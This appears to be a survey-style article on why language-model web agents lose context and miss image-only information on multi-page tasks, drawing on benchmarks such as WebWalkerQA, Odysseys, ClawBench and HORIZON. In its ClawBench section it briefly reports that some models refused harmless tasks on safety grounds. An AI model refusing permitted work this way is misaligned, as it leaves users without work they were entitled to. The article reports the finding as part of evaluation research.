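# How language-model web agents fail on multi-page tasks: lost context and text-only perception

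## How a web agent reads pages and remembers them

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as comparing two products or filing a support ticket, and the model clicks, types and scrolls through websites until it finds the answer or makes the requested change. Some agents are built into a browser, like Perplexity's Comet or Gemini in Chrome. Others, like the open-source Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside.

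The model controls the browser through ordinary code, which Iqbal (2026) calls the harness in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. The harness gives the model a view of the page and executes the model's decisions. Much of what goes wrong on longer tasks happens because the model works from what the harness passes to it, which is one page at a time and often only that page's text.

Take an invented conference, Phonetics Forum 2027, with this invented website:

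```
Home
├─ For authors
│   └─ Call for papers
│       └─ Important dates    text: "Full papers due 14 March 2027"
└─ Attend
    └─ Venue                  banner image: "Porto, 6–9 September"
```

A user asks an agent for the submission deadline and the host city, which are on different pages. The deadline is in ordinary text three links below the home page. The city's name appears only inside a picture on another branch of the site.

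### Once round the loop

The browser loads the home page and runs its scripts. The harness then builds an observation, which is what the model receives about the current page, as text, an image, or both. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, the observation also includes the page's address and a list of open tabs. The harness sends the model the observation along with the user's instruction and some record of earlier steps.

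The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and names one action, such as `click [7]`. The harness finds the element with that number and clicks it in the browser. The "For authors" page loads, the harness adds the step to its record, and the next round starts from the new page. Researchers call this a ReAct loop, after a 2022 prompting method that alternates reasoning with acting.

In WebArena, the agent can click, hover, type, press keys and scroll; open, switch and close tabs; go back, go forward or go to a URL; and stop with an answer. A run normally ends when the agent stops with an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the harness also ended a run after 30 steps, or earlier if the model repeated one action more than three times on the same observation.

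Each round takes time and money. *Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) profiled three agents on 151 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. The median delay per step was 4.7 seconds for the model and 6.6 seconds for the browser, and whole tasks took 30 to 120 seconds and cost $0.20 to $0.50. In the median task, two thirds of the steps only moved the agent between pages. The median page offered at least 212 links, buttons and form fields, so even this navigation means repeatedly picking one element out of a couple of hundred.

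The conference task has the same structure. A direct route goes from Home through "For authors" and "Call for papers" to "Important dates", returns directly to Home, and then goes through "Attend" to "Venue". The agent makes seven observations along this route, and two of them contain any part of the answer.

### One fragment, five views

A browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model (DOM), which holds every element, attribute and piece of text. MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree* describes a second tree, which the browser derives from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive technology. Its entries have a role (what kind of thing this is), a name, a description and a state. In the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, the markup `<button>Post Comment</button>` becomes an entry with the role "button",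 the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable".

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, a benchmark that recreates websites from different eras of the web, print one page in four of the forms that agents receive. The top of the conference home page, in similar conventions, would look like this as HTML, the written form of the DOM:

```
<header bid="4" class="site-head">
  <h1 bid="5">Phonetics Forum 2027</h1>
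  <nav bid="6" class="main-nav" style="z-index:20">
    <a bid="7" class="nav-link" href="/authors">For authors</a>
    <a bid="8" class="nav-link" href="/attend">Attend</a>
  </nav>
  <img bid="9" class="logo" src="/img/logo-27.svg">
</header>
```

The `bid` numbers are not part of the website. The harness adds them so that the model has something to point at. The accessibility tree of the same fragment keeps the numbers and drops most of the rest:

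```
[5] heading 'Phonetics Forum 2027'
[6] navigation ''
    [7] link 'For authors', clickable
    [8] link 'Attend', clickable
[9] image ''
```

The logo has an entry but no name, because the site's author wrote no description for it. Harnesses handle such entries differently. *Region4Web* (2026) modifies a standard procedure that filters out nodes without accessible content, so that an image with an empty name carries its file address instead. For *VisualWebArena*, a benchmark of visually grounded tasks, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran a captioning model over every image and inserted the caption into the tree.

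Plain extracted text is barer still:

```
Phonetics Forum 2027
For authors
Attend
```

This is enough for reading, but it gives the model nothing to click on.

A screenshot captures the rendered page as pixels, so it preserves layout and pictures, such as the title in large type, the two links beside it and the logo in its colours. It has no element numbers, so an agent that works from the screenshot alone has to give screen coordinates for each click. Koh and colleagues preferred element numbers to coordinates because many models of the time had not been trained to point that precisely.

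Set-of-Marks joins the image to the numbers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, introduced it for images in general, laying visible marks over regions so that a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) could refer to them. Koh and colleagues adapted it to web pages. Their harness draws a numbered box around every element that a user can operate, and sends the marked screenshot along with a text list of the marks:

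```
                         ┌7────────────┐  ┌8───────┐
 Phonetics Forum 2027    │ For authors │  │ Attend │    (logo)
                         └─────────────┘  └────────┘

 [7] link "For authors"
 [8] link "Attend"
```

The five views differ greatly in cost. Models read text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and users pay by the token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the input to GPT-5.1 on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform. An average step used 6,720 tokens with the accessibility tree and 56,653 with HTML, more than eight times as many. Adding a screenshot to the tree raised the total by roughly 700 tokens, to 7,446, though other models count images differently.

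Set-of-Marks sends one image of the same size plus its list of elements, so the size of its input depends mostly on how many elements the page has. Plain text should be shorter than the tree because it omits the roles and numbers. HTML can be much longer than the tree, even for a single element. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes one form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes over 100 lines of HTML and a few lines of tree.

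Reading the tree takes less compute than reading HTML, but which works better depends on the model. In the same experiments by Enomoto and colleagues, GPT-5.1 on its high reasoning setting completed 55.8% of tasks from the tree and 73.3% from HTML, which here also included layout data such as the stacking order of overlapping elements. The smaller gpt-oss-20b completed 46.4% from the tree but only 27.6% from HTML, where it more often named elements that did not exist.

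Current products and frameworks read pages in different ways. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, class the computer-use agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as screenshot readers and Browser Use as a DOM reader, while the browsing component of Microsoft's AutoGen uses the accessibility tree together with marks. The choice affects both what information an agent gets and when it gets it. A button below the visible part of the page can already be in the text, but an agent that reads screenshots has to scroll down to see it.

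Some recent harnesses give the agent each page as both a tree and a screenshot. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for every page and also lists audio and video sources as entries in the tree. An agent can call `transcribe()` on an audio or video entry, and the transcript is added to the tree at the next step.

### The notation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Act*, write the observation at step t as a pair:

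o_t = (d_t, v_t)

Here d_t is the structured text of the page and v_t is the screenshot. A text-only agent receives d_t alone.

Let q be the user's instruction, s the fixed system prompt that explains the job and the available actions, and H_(t−1) the history, meaning the record of earlier steps that the harness puts back into the model's input. The model is a policy π_θ, where θ stands for its trained weights. It produces a short rationale r_t and an action a_t:

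(r_t, a_t) ~ π_θ( · | s, q, H_(t−1), o_t )

The sign "~" means "drawn from". Given everything to the right of the bar, the model assigns a probability to each possible output, and one of those outputs becomes the next step.

The observation o_t shows only part of the website's state, which also includes the contents of a shopping basket, the database behind the pages, and all the pages that are not open. Koh and colleagues therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting on incomplete information. Each action moves the site into a new state by a fixed rule, and the agent observes only part of the result.

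Under the formula, having seen a page earlier does not by itself affect what the agent does next. Suppose the agent opened the page with the deadline three steps ago in one run but not in another, and the history does not record the deadline. If both runs then reach the same page with the same instruction and the same history, their inputs are identical, so each possible next action has the same probability in both.

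### What carries over

The model can use information from an earlier page only if it is in the history or in a separate store. WebArena included a scratchpad site for taking notes, and WebWalker, a text-based agent from 2025, has a second component that keeps notes. If the information is in neither place, the agent has to open the page again.

The simplest history keeps every past observation in full, but it uses many tokens. Using the accessibility tree, Enomoto and colleagues measured 6,720 input tokens per step when the harness kept only the current page, 26,184 when it also kept the pages from the past four steps, and 39,011 when it kept the past nine. (The totals are less than five and ten times the single-page figure partly because the first steps of a task have few earlier pages to keep.) Keeping only the changes between observations reduced the nine-step total to 13,670.

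Most harnesses keep only part of the agent's history. Zhou and colleagues gave their baseline agents only the current page and the previous action. Li and colleagues report that most earlier work keeps past actions and rationales within a sliding window and discards old screenshots and DOM text. The text harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) caps the input at 26,000 tokens and replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts when a conversation would exceed that limit.

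Under the common policy of keeping only actions and rationales, the text of a page stays in the history only if the model copied it into its reasoning. On the direct route through the conference site, the deadline is in o_4, the "Important dates" page. When the agent opens "Venue" at step 7, o_7 contains nothing about deadlines, so the date has to be in H_6. It is there if the rationale at step 4 was "the deadline is 14 March 2027, now I need the city", but not if the rationale was "found the deadline, now I need the city", which records only that the agent found the date.

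An agent that has lost earlier context may answer only half the question or search the site again for a page it has already read. An agent that reads only text can open the "Venue" page and still not learn that the conference is in Porto, because the location appears only in an image and the agent receives just an image entry with no name.

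## How multi-page tasks are tested and how agents score

To measure how often agents lose part of an answer, researchers need questions that no single page can answer. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebWalkerQA, a set of 680 questions about 1,373 pages on the official websites of conferences, organisations, educational institutions and games. Half of the questions can be answered from one page (single-source), and the other half need information from two (multi-source).

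Wu and colleagues crawled each site from its home page, gave GPT-4o one page or a pair of pages, and had it write questions with short answers. Human annotators then corrected the questions and answers. An agent gets a question and the home page's address, and can only click links. GPT-4 compares the agent's answer with the reference answer.

A single-source question is easy if its page is at depth 2, medium at depth 3 and hard at depth 4. For a multi-source question, Wu and colleagues add the depths of the two pages. Sums of 2 to 4 are easy, 4 to 6 medium and 6 to 8 hard, with overlaps at 4 and 6. If depth counts clicks from the home page, the question about Phonetics Forum 2027 has pages at depths 3 and 2, so it is medium, with a sum of 5. Depth is only a rough guide to difficulty, since well-labelled links can make a deep page easy to reach. This is probably why agents did relatively well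 on conference sites.

Wu and colleagues designed the benchmark to test reasoning over text. Its scores can therefore show how well agents combine information from different pages, but they show little about how agents handle information that appears only in images.

### The explorer and the critic

Along with the questions, Wu and colleagues built WebWalker, an agent that splits the work between two language-model components. One of them, the explorer, picks one link to follow at each step but never answers the question itself. It receives the current page's text, a list of the page's links with their addresses, and the full record of its earlier thoughts, actions and pages.

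The critic runs after every step of the explorer. It reads the question, the current page and the explorer's action, adds anything useful to its own notes, and judges whether the notes are enough to answer the question. If they are, it writes the answer and the run ends. Otherwise the explorer clicks again, up to a limit of 15 actions.

On the conference site, a run could go like this:

```
click  page opened        critic's notes              enough?
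1      For authors        (empty)                     no
2      Call for papers    (empty)                     no
3      Important dates    papers due 14 March 2027    no
4      Home               papers due 14 March 2027    no
5      Attend             papers due 14 March 2027    no
6      Venue              papers due 14 March 2027    no
```

After the third click, the deadline stays in the notes even as the explorer's record grows. The sixth click opens the right page for the city, but the critic also reads only text, so it can't get any information from the banner. The explorer then has nine actions left and keeps clicking unless the critic settles for a guess.

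### What the notes were worth

Wu and colleagues compared WebWalker with a plain ReAct agent, which has no critic. With GPT-4o as the model, the two answered these percentages of questions correctly:

| Questions | Number | ReAct | WebWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source, easy | 80 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Single-source, medium | 140 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Single-source, hard | 120 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Multi-source, easy | 80 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
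| Multi-source, medium | 140 | 31.4 | 34.3 |
| Multi-source, hard | 120 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| All | 680 | 33.8 | 37.5 |

WebWalker's accuracy fell from 55.0% on the easiest single-source questions to 15.8% on the hardest multi-source ones. At every difficulty level, it was less accurate on questions that required a second page.

WebWalker answered 25 more questions than ReAct overall. The 80 easy multi-source questions account for 12 of that gain, and the 240 hard questions for just one. Keeping notes should help most when the answer is spread over two pages, and with GPT-4o it did, adding 17 correct answers on multi-source questions. Other models did not reliably benefit. With Qwen-Plus, both agents answered 84 multi-source questions, and with Qwen2.5-72B, WebWalker answered six fewer than ReAct. Three smaller Qwen models gained between 4 and 14, so the benefit does not follow model size in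 any simple way.

In failed runs, agents gave up, settled on the wrong page, ran out of clicks, or visited the page with the answer but still answered wrongly. Smaller models using ReAct tended to give up after a few clicks, whether or not they had found anything relevant. Raising the click limit from 5 to 25 improved WebWalker's scores with Qwen-Plus, although successful runs were usually short. GPT-4o's correct answers to hard multi-source questions took 6.6 clicks on average.

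Web search did not solve the problem. Kimi, a commercial assistant with web search, answered 77.5% of the easy single-source questions but only 26.3% of the easy multi-source ones. The best commercial system, Tongyi, scored 40.7% overall. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 9.9% without web access, so the models could not have answered many of these questions from memory.

These results are now mostly outdated. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports 69.3% on all 680 questions for NIS-Agent, a system for long research tasks, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model dates from early 2025, so current models can probably score higher. The rise from 37.5% reflects both a better model and a different harness with different tools.

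Recent methods are harder to compare with each other. Full runs are expensive, so nearly all of these methods were tested on a random sample of the questions. NIS-Agent scored 68.5% on a sample of 200, close to its full result. But at that accuracy, a sample that size has a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, which is larger than WebWalker's gain over ReAct.

### Odysseys: tasks across several websites

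WebWalkerQA keeps the agent on one site and asks for a short answer. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) sets 200 much longer tasks on the live internet. The researchers recruited 248 people to describe tasks from their own browsing histories, and kept 696 usable descriptions out of 2,380. GPT-5.4 chained related descriptions into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote 30 more and selected another 80 hard tasks from candidates that GPT-5.4 had generated.

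One easy task is to judge whether a week's driving is too risky. The agent has to find the current weather in Baltimore, the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse, any alerts around Rittman, Ohio, and the snowfall shown on a forecast graphic for Mount Holly, then summarise the risk at each place. A hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each.

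Each task has between 3 and 12 separate requirements, 6.1 on average. A language model checks them one at a time against the agent's actions and screenshots. Jang and colleagues report both the average share of requirements that an agent met and the share of tasks on which it met all of them. With a limit of 100 steps, some of the results were (in percent):

| Model | Requirements met | Tasks fully met | Easy | Medium | Hard |
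|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 44.5 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4 | 33.5 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 31.0 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6 | 13.5 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 |

The last three columns show the share of easy, medium and hard tasks that the agent fully completed. Opus 4.6 nearly always completed the easy tasks but rarely completed the hard ones, which make up 109 of the 200 tasks.

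These agents work from screenshots, so text-only perception cannot explain much of what went wrong. Opus 4.6 most often failed because it kept researching and never wrote the document or spreadsheet the user had asked for, which happened in 6 of the 12 runs where it met no requirements. In 4 of its 7 runs with a score of zero, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan and then stopped after a few steps, sometimes before using the browser. Both models got stuck on tasks with many parallel parts, such as the stadium trip, where they kept collecting schedules and never reached flights or hotels.

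### When the limit is the number of steps

Opus 4.6 hit the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks. Jang and colleagues therefore ran it again with a limit of 200, and the share of tasks it fully met climbed steadily:

| Steps allowed | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully met (%) | 44.5 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.5 |

Allowing more steps removed more than half of the original shortfall, with no change to the model, its memory or its view of the page. An agent that had lost track of its task would gain little from another hundred steps, so I don't think the 44.5% measures lost context. The extra steps are expensive, since the first 100 already take Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost $2.50 per task.

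Even if every run still going at step 200 had succeeded, Opus 4.6 would have reached only 86%. In one run, planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and filtering baseball games, and never produced the summary the user wanted. In another, it opened seven or eight pages of clinical trials, then switched to fetching the data with a script. It left the document empty and met none of the task's seven requirements.

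The agent in the birthday run seems to have lost track of its goal, but an agent that remembered the request and allocated its steps badly could behave the same way.

The extra steps did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which had fully completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and still only one by step 200, while Opus 4.6's score on the same tasks rose from about 10% to 65%. Qwen3.5-9B often switched back and forth between tabs without completing any part of the task.

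The harness can matter as much as the step limit. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave the model a terminal and let it write programs that open and control browser sessions, instead of choosing one click at a time. The Daily Pac's *Microsoft Research Releases Webwright* (2026) reports a score of 60.1% on Odysseys, against 33.5% for GPT-5.4 in the ordinary setup. A program can visit 30 pages in a loop and save what it finds to a file, which likely helps on long tasks.

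### Newer models and harder websites

The Odysseys table includes only models from before the summer of 2026. Later models have been scored on OSWorld 2.0, a related test of 108 long computer tasks, some of which involve websites. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%.

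The public leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 shows both the share of tasks completed in full and the average share of checkpoints passed. The checkpoint average can't be lower than the full-completion rate, so whichever measure the 77.9% is, Fable 5.1 completed at most that share of tasks in full, and possibly far fewer. On Odysseys, the two measures differ by 24 points for Opus 4.6. Current models are clearly much better at long tasks than the models of 2025, but these scores cover office software and file handling as well as web browsing.

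In September 2026, news reports gave a much higher failure rate, with the best agents failing two out of three everyday tasks. The figure comes from *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), which tested eight models on 153 tasks, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. Each task ends with a request that would place the order or send the form. The test software blocks that request before it reaches the website.

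Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1% and GLM-5 with 24.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed.

Many of these failures have little to do with memory or perception. Websites blocked the agents as bots, and some models refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step but did not submit. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 found a product, put it in the basket and stopped halfway through typing the street address, after 121 browser actions (机器之心's news report *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形*, September 2026). GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and often simply ended the run.

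Failed runs were usually longer than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. Many of the extra calls were repeated attempts to get past a bot check or reach the submit step. More steps turned failures into successes on Odysseys, but many of these agents were already spending their steps on actions that could not work.

The second version of ClawBench, which has 130 tasks, distinguishes reaching the final step from getting the details right. According to NAIL Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard*, software first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request to the right address, and a language model then checks the request's contents. In the first results, from May 2026, the leading entry, GLM-5.1 with a harness called Hermes, sent the right kind of request in 48.5% of runs but passed both checks in only 18.5% (ClawBench,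 2026). Most of the runs that reached the final step therefore had an error in the submission. The agent may have forgotten a detail along the way, but it could also have misread a field or misunderstood an instruction.

### Who grades the run

It is often unclear whether an agent succeeded at a long task. Many benchmarks give a language model the whole run and have it return a single pass or fail. Jang and colleagues compared such a judge with their own method, which grades each requirement separately and passes the run only if all of them pass. The comparison used 120 runs by Opus 4.6 that people had labelled.

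The usual measure of agreement between graders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a run. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Measured against the human labels, the whole-run judge had a kappa of 0.51 and grading by requirement had a kappa of 0.85. The whole-run judge was mostly too strict and failed about 30% of the runs that people had passed.

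This is good evidence for grading by requirement, but the people in the study also labelled the runs one requirement at a time, so the better method was compared with human labels based on the same definition of success. People who judged each run as a whole might have agreed with it less.

Simple percentages of agreement can be very misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that their automatic judge for ClawBench agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs and agreed only on failures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about −0.08 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.85 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's score of 6.5% is probably about right, but it is of little use for finding out which tasks the model can do.

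Automatic checks that use no language model also make mistakes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker had rejected a valid result or because the task was impossible. On WebArena the figure was 21.7%, though from only 23 runs. Because they examined only recorded failures, they did not measure how often benchmarks pass a run that should have failed.

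The two language-model judges that Dong and colleagues used to audit the checkers also needed to see the pages. Without screenshots, the judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts, respectively, and caught far fewer of the checkers' mistakes.

### One score, several causes

Even an accurate score does not show why an agent failed. Suppose an agent gives the deadline for Phonetics Forum 2027 but leaves out the city, so it scores one out of two when graded by requirement. It may never have opened the "Venue" page, it may have opened the page but been unable to read the banner, or it may have seen the city and lost it before writing the answer. Each failure needs a different fix, and identifying which one occurred requires the record of the run.

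Dong and colleagues tried to sort the 122 genuine failures in their audit by cause. In the largest group, 36 runs, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". In another 20 runs the agent looped without finding a new plan, and in 18 it violated the instructions. Only 2 runs failed because the agent had lost information from an earlier step.

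I don't think this result is enough to show that lost context is a very minor problem. Dong and colleagues assigned each failed run to a single cause, the earliest one that made it fail, and an agent that has forgotten what it already tried may look exactly like one that is stuck in a loop. The two language-model judges also agreed only moderately about causes (kappa = 0.41). Many of the runs came from benchmarks with fairly short tasks, where an agent has less to forget.

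## How agents lose their place and their goal when pages change

When a browser opens a new page, the harness discards the old observation unless its code keeps a copy. The rule for what to keep is the history policy. On the direct route through the conference site, the agent reads the deadline at step 4, on "Important dates", and reaches "Venue" at step 7. Under three common policies, the model would then have these pages in its input:

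| History policy | Pages in the input at step 7 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Current page only | Venue | missing |
| Last three pages | Home, Attend, Venue | missing |
| All pages | Home, For authors, Call for papers, Important dates, Home, Attend, Venue | present |

### Overwritten, cut off or buried

If the harness keeps only the current page, each new page replaces the last, and the deadline disappears at step 5, when the agent returns to the home page. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's state similarly, as its past actions plus the current page. That state includes the fact that the agent opened "Important dates", but not what it read there.

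A sliding window only delays the loss. A window of three pages still holds the deadline at step 6 but drops it at step 7, when the agent needs it for the answer. A window of four pages would be enough here, but not on a site with one more menu to click through. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scrolls down a long list of a software project's contributors and loses the figures it read at the top.

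Keeping every page avoids this, but the deadline is then one line among seven pages, with the home page included twice. If the pages were as long as the WorkArena pages that Enomoto and colleagues measured, the input would be about 47,000 tokens long, and the deadline would take up perhaps a dozen. Other pages may also give other dates, such as the end of early registration. The model can easily pick the wrong date or overlook the deadline.

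Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that a major reason agents lose track of their task is that they read the whole accessibility tree before every action, even if nothing on the page has changed. They estimate that a typical tree is 20,000 to 80,000 tokens long. In their invented example, a user wants wireless headphones for under $200. A cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button, and the agent clicks "Accept" but treats the headphones as added. When it finds the basket empty, it starts a new search and ends up at the checkout with a wired pair for $350.

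Gaur and Lane ran no experiments, and an agent with a short history could also misread the banner. More text is not always harmful, since GPT-5.1 did better with long HTML than with the much shorter tree in Enomoto and colleagues' tests.

### What the history never contained

Even a complete history can omit information the agent needs, because a page's text leaves out much of the page's state. Suppose "Important dates" had a menu for switching between posters and full papers, and always opened on posters. The agent selects full papers, reads 14 March 2027 and leaves the page. If it returns to check the date, the page may show posters again, with a different deadline. Some websites store the selection in the page's address, so reopening that address restores it, but others keep it only while the page is open.

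The scroll position can reset too, and an agent that works from screenshots then sees the top of the page instead of the paragraph it was reading. Other open tabs appear in the model's input only if the harness lists them, as WebArena's does. Element numbers may change each time a page loads, so repeating `click [8]` from an earlier step can hit a different link. Wang, Bai and colleagues mention reused element numbers as one of the small errors that build up over a long run. V-GEMS, a 2026 extension of WebWalker, keeps a stack of visited addresses for going back, but an address alone may not restore the scroll position, open tabs or element numbers.

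### The same symptoms from opposite causes

An agent can loop when its input leaves out what it found on earlier pages. Suppose the city were in ordinary text, and the model received only the instruction, the current page and the previous action, as in Zhou and colleagues' baseline. On "Venue", the agent finds Porto but doesn't have the deadline, so it goes to "Important dates". There it finds the deadline but no longer has the city, so it returns to "Venue". Its input is then exactly the same as on its first visit, so it could repeat these steps until it reaches the step limit.

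An agent with a full history can loop as well. The record of its earlier visits is in the input, but the model has to notice, somewhere in tens of thousands of tokens, that it has already tried this. The other common symptoms also have two possible causes:

| Symptom | The record is missing | The record is there, but the model overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | Each visit looks like the first | It misses the line showing that the last click did nothing |
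| Wandering | It searches again for a page it has read | It follows leads from an earlier, unrelated search |
| Stopping early | It answers with the city alone | It takes many failed attempts as proof that no answer exists |
| Wrong goal | It works from a summary that left out a condition | It carries on with another task in the history |

The agent's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of the cause. A better check is to search the model's input at the step where the agent went wrong. If "14 March 2027" is missing from the input, even a perfect model would have to go back to find it. If the date is there, a better model might have used it.

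### HORIZON: dropped or ignored

HORIZON, the benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues built, has separate labels for these two cases. "Memory limitation" means that the information has dropped out of the input. "Catastrophic forgetting" means that it is still there but the agent no longer acts on it, as when an agent filters a shop for new items and much later puts a renewed one in the basket. (Elsewhere in the paper, the definition of forgetting also covers limited context windows, so the line between the labels is not very firm.)

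For the web part of HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues built longer tasks by joining WebArena tasks that GPT-5-mini could already do. One requires the agent to find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order cost. Success collapsed after only a few parts, and agents completed 185 of 767 web runs (24.1%).

Some of this decline would happen even if the agent forgot nothing. If an agent completes each part with probability p, and the parts are independent, it completes all k parts with probability p^k. At 80% per part, that gives 51% for three parts and 33% for five. The success rates alone are not enough to determine how much forgetting adds to the decline.

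A language model then labeled each failed run. In the web runs, it attributed 74.9% of failures to planning errors, 11.3% to the environment, such as a page that did not load, and 6.2% to memory limitations. All other labels, including catastrophic forgetting, made up the remaining 7.6%, so at most about 14% of web failures had a memory label. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, but their web results support this only for planning.

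Some failures labeled as planning errors may involve lost context, though, because the two can look the same from the agent's actions alone. In one run, the agent added a laundry detergent to a wish list, confirmed that it was there, looked up the cancelled order, and then started searching for a detergent again. In another, it read that the cancelled order had cost $365.42, opened the video games section, and then went back to look for the cancelled order.

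The labels are also somewhat uncertain. On 40 runs, the language model's labels agreed closely with one human expert's (kappa = 0.84), but two experts' labels agreed only moderately well with each other (kappa = 0.61). The main text attributes the results to GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, while a figure caption attributes the same results to two older models.

### Stuck midway

Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for repeated actions in failed runs instead of judging why the runs failed. They ran agents on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the failures by fixed rules. An agent "got stuck midway" if its last few actions were identical or it kept repeating a short sequence.

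The paper reports this result inconsistently. Its introduction says Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in nearly 50% of all runs, and Gaur and Lane repeat that claim. The results section instead says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Gemma, a smaller open model, got stuck in 42% to 49% of failed runs. Both statements can be true of Gemini only if it failed nearly every task, which is unlikely because the much older GPT-4 Turbo completed 17.6% of tasks. The figure is therefore probably a share of failed runs.

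Getting stuck was still the most common way to fail. But the rule is based only on the agent's actions, so it can't show whether the agent had forgotten its earlier clicks. Agents can also go wrong without forgetting anything. In one run, the agent had to find where the series *The Chair* was filmed in Pennsylvania. At step 3 it opened the article about a 2007 film with the same title, and the rest of the run followed from that choice.

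Wang, Gooding and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals. Before each action, the model reviewed its past screenshots and actions, marked which subgoals it had reached and planned the next one. This raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points. The checklist reminds the model of its goal, but it also breaks the task into smaller steps, so the gain could come from better planning as well as from better memory.

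*Avenir-Web* uses a similar checklist, which is meant to prevent what Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) call navigational drift, in which an agent loses track of its progress as it moves across pages. The checklist starts with two to six short items, and a small model updates one of them after every action. The agent completed 53.7% of the 300 live-website tasks in Online-Mind2Web. That score is for the whole system, which also looks up online guides to each website and uses a new way of locating buttons.

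### Inserting other people's errands

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would have succeeded with a cleaner history, which sorting failures afterwards can't show. They kept the tasks fixed and changed the history. From 543 tasks on live websites, they selected 56 that their agent had completed with Claude 3.5 or 3.7. They then split each task in two, so that the second part could be understood only from the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near a certain airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport".

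After the agent finished the first part, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Each inserted step contained a thought, an action, a reflection on the result and the page's address, but not the page itself. They also moved the browser to the last page of the last inserted task. To do the second part, the agent then had to work out from its history what the user was referring to and return to the right website.

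Software checked whether the agent passed each task's required steps, which averaged 4.5 per task. The agent received both the accessibility tree and a Set-of-Marks screenshot of the current page, so it was not limited to text.

With nothing inserted, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks and o4-mini 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 fell to 2.7% and o4-mini to 21.2%. Those differences are far larger than the standard errors, which were all below 4 points. Across the experiment, runs ended like this (in percent):

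| Model | Succeeded | Looped until the step limit | Hit the limit without looping | Stopped too early | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

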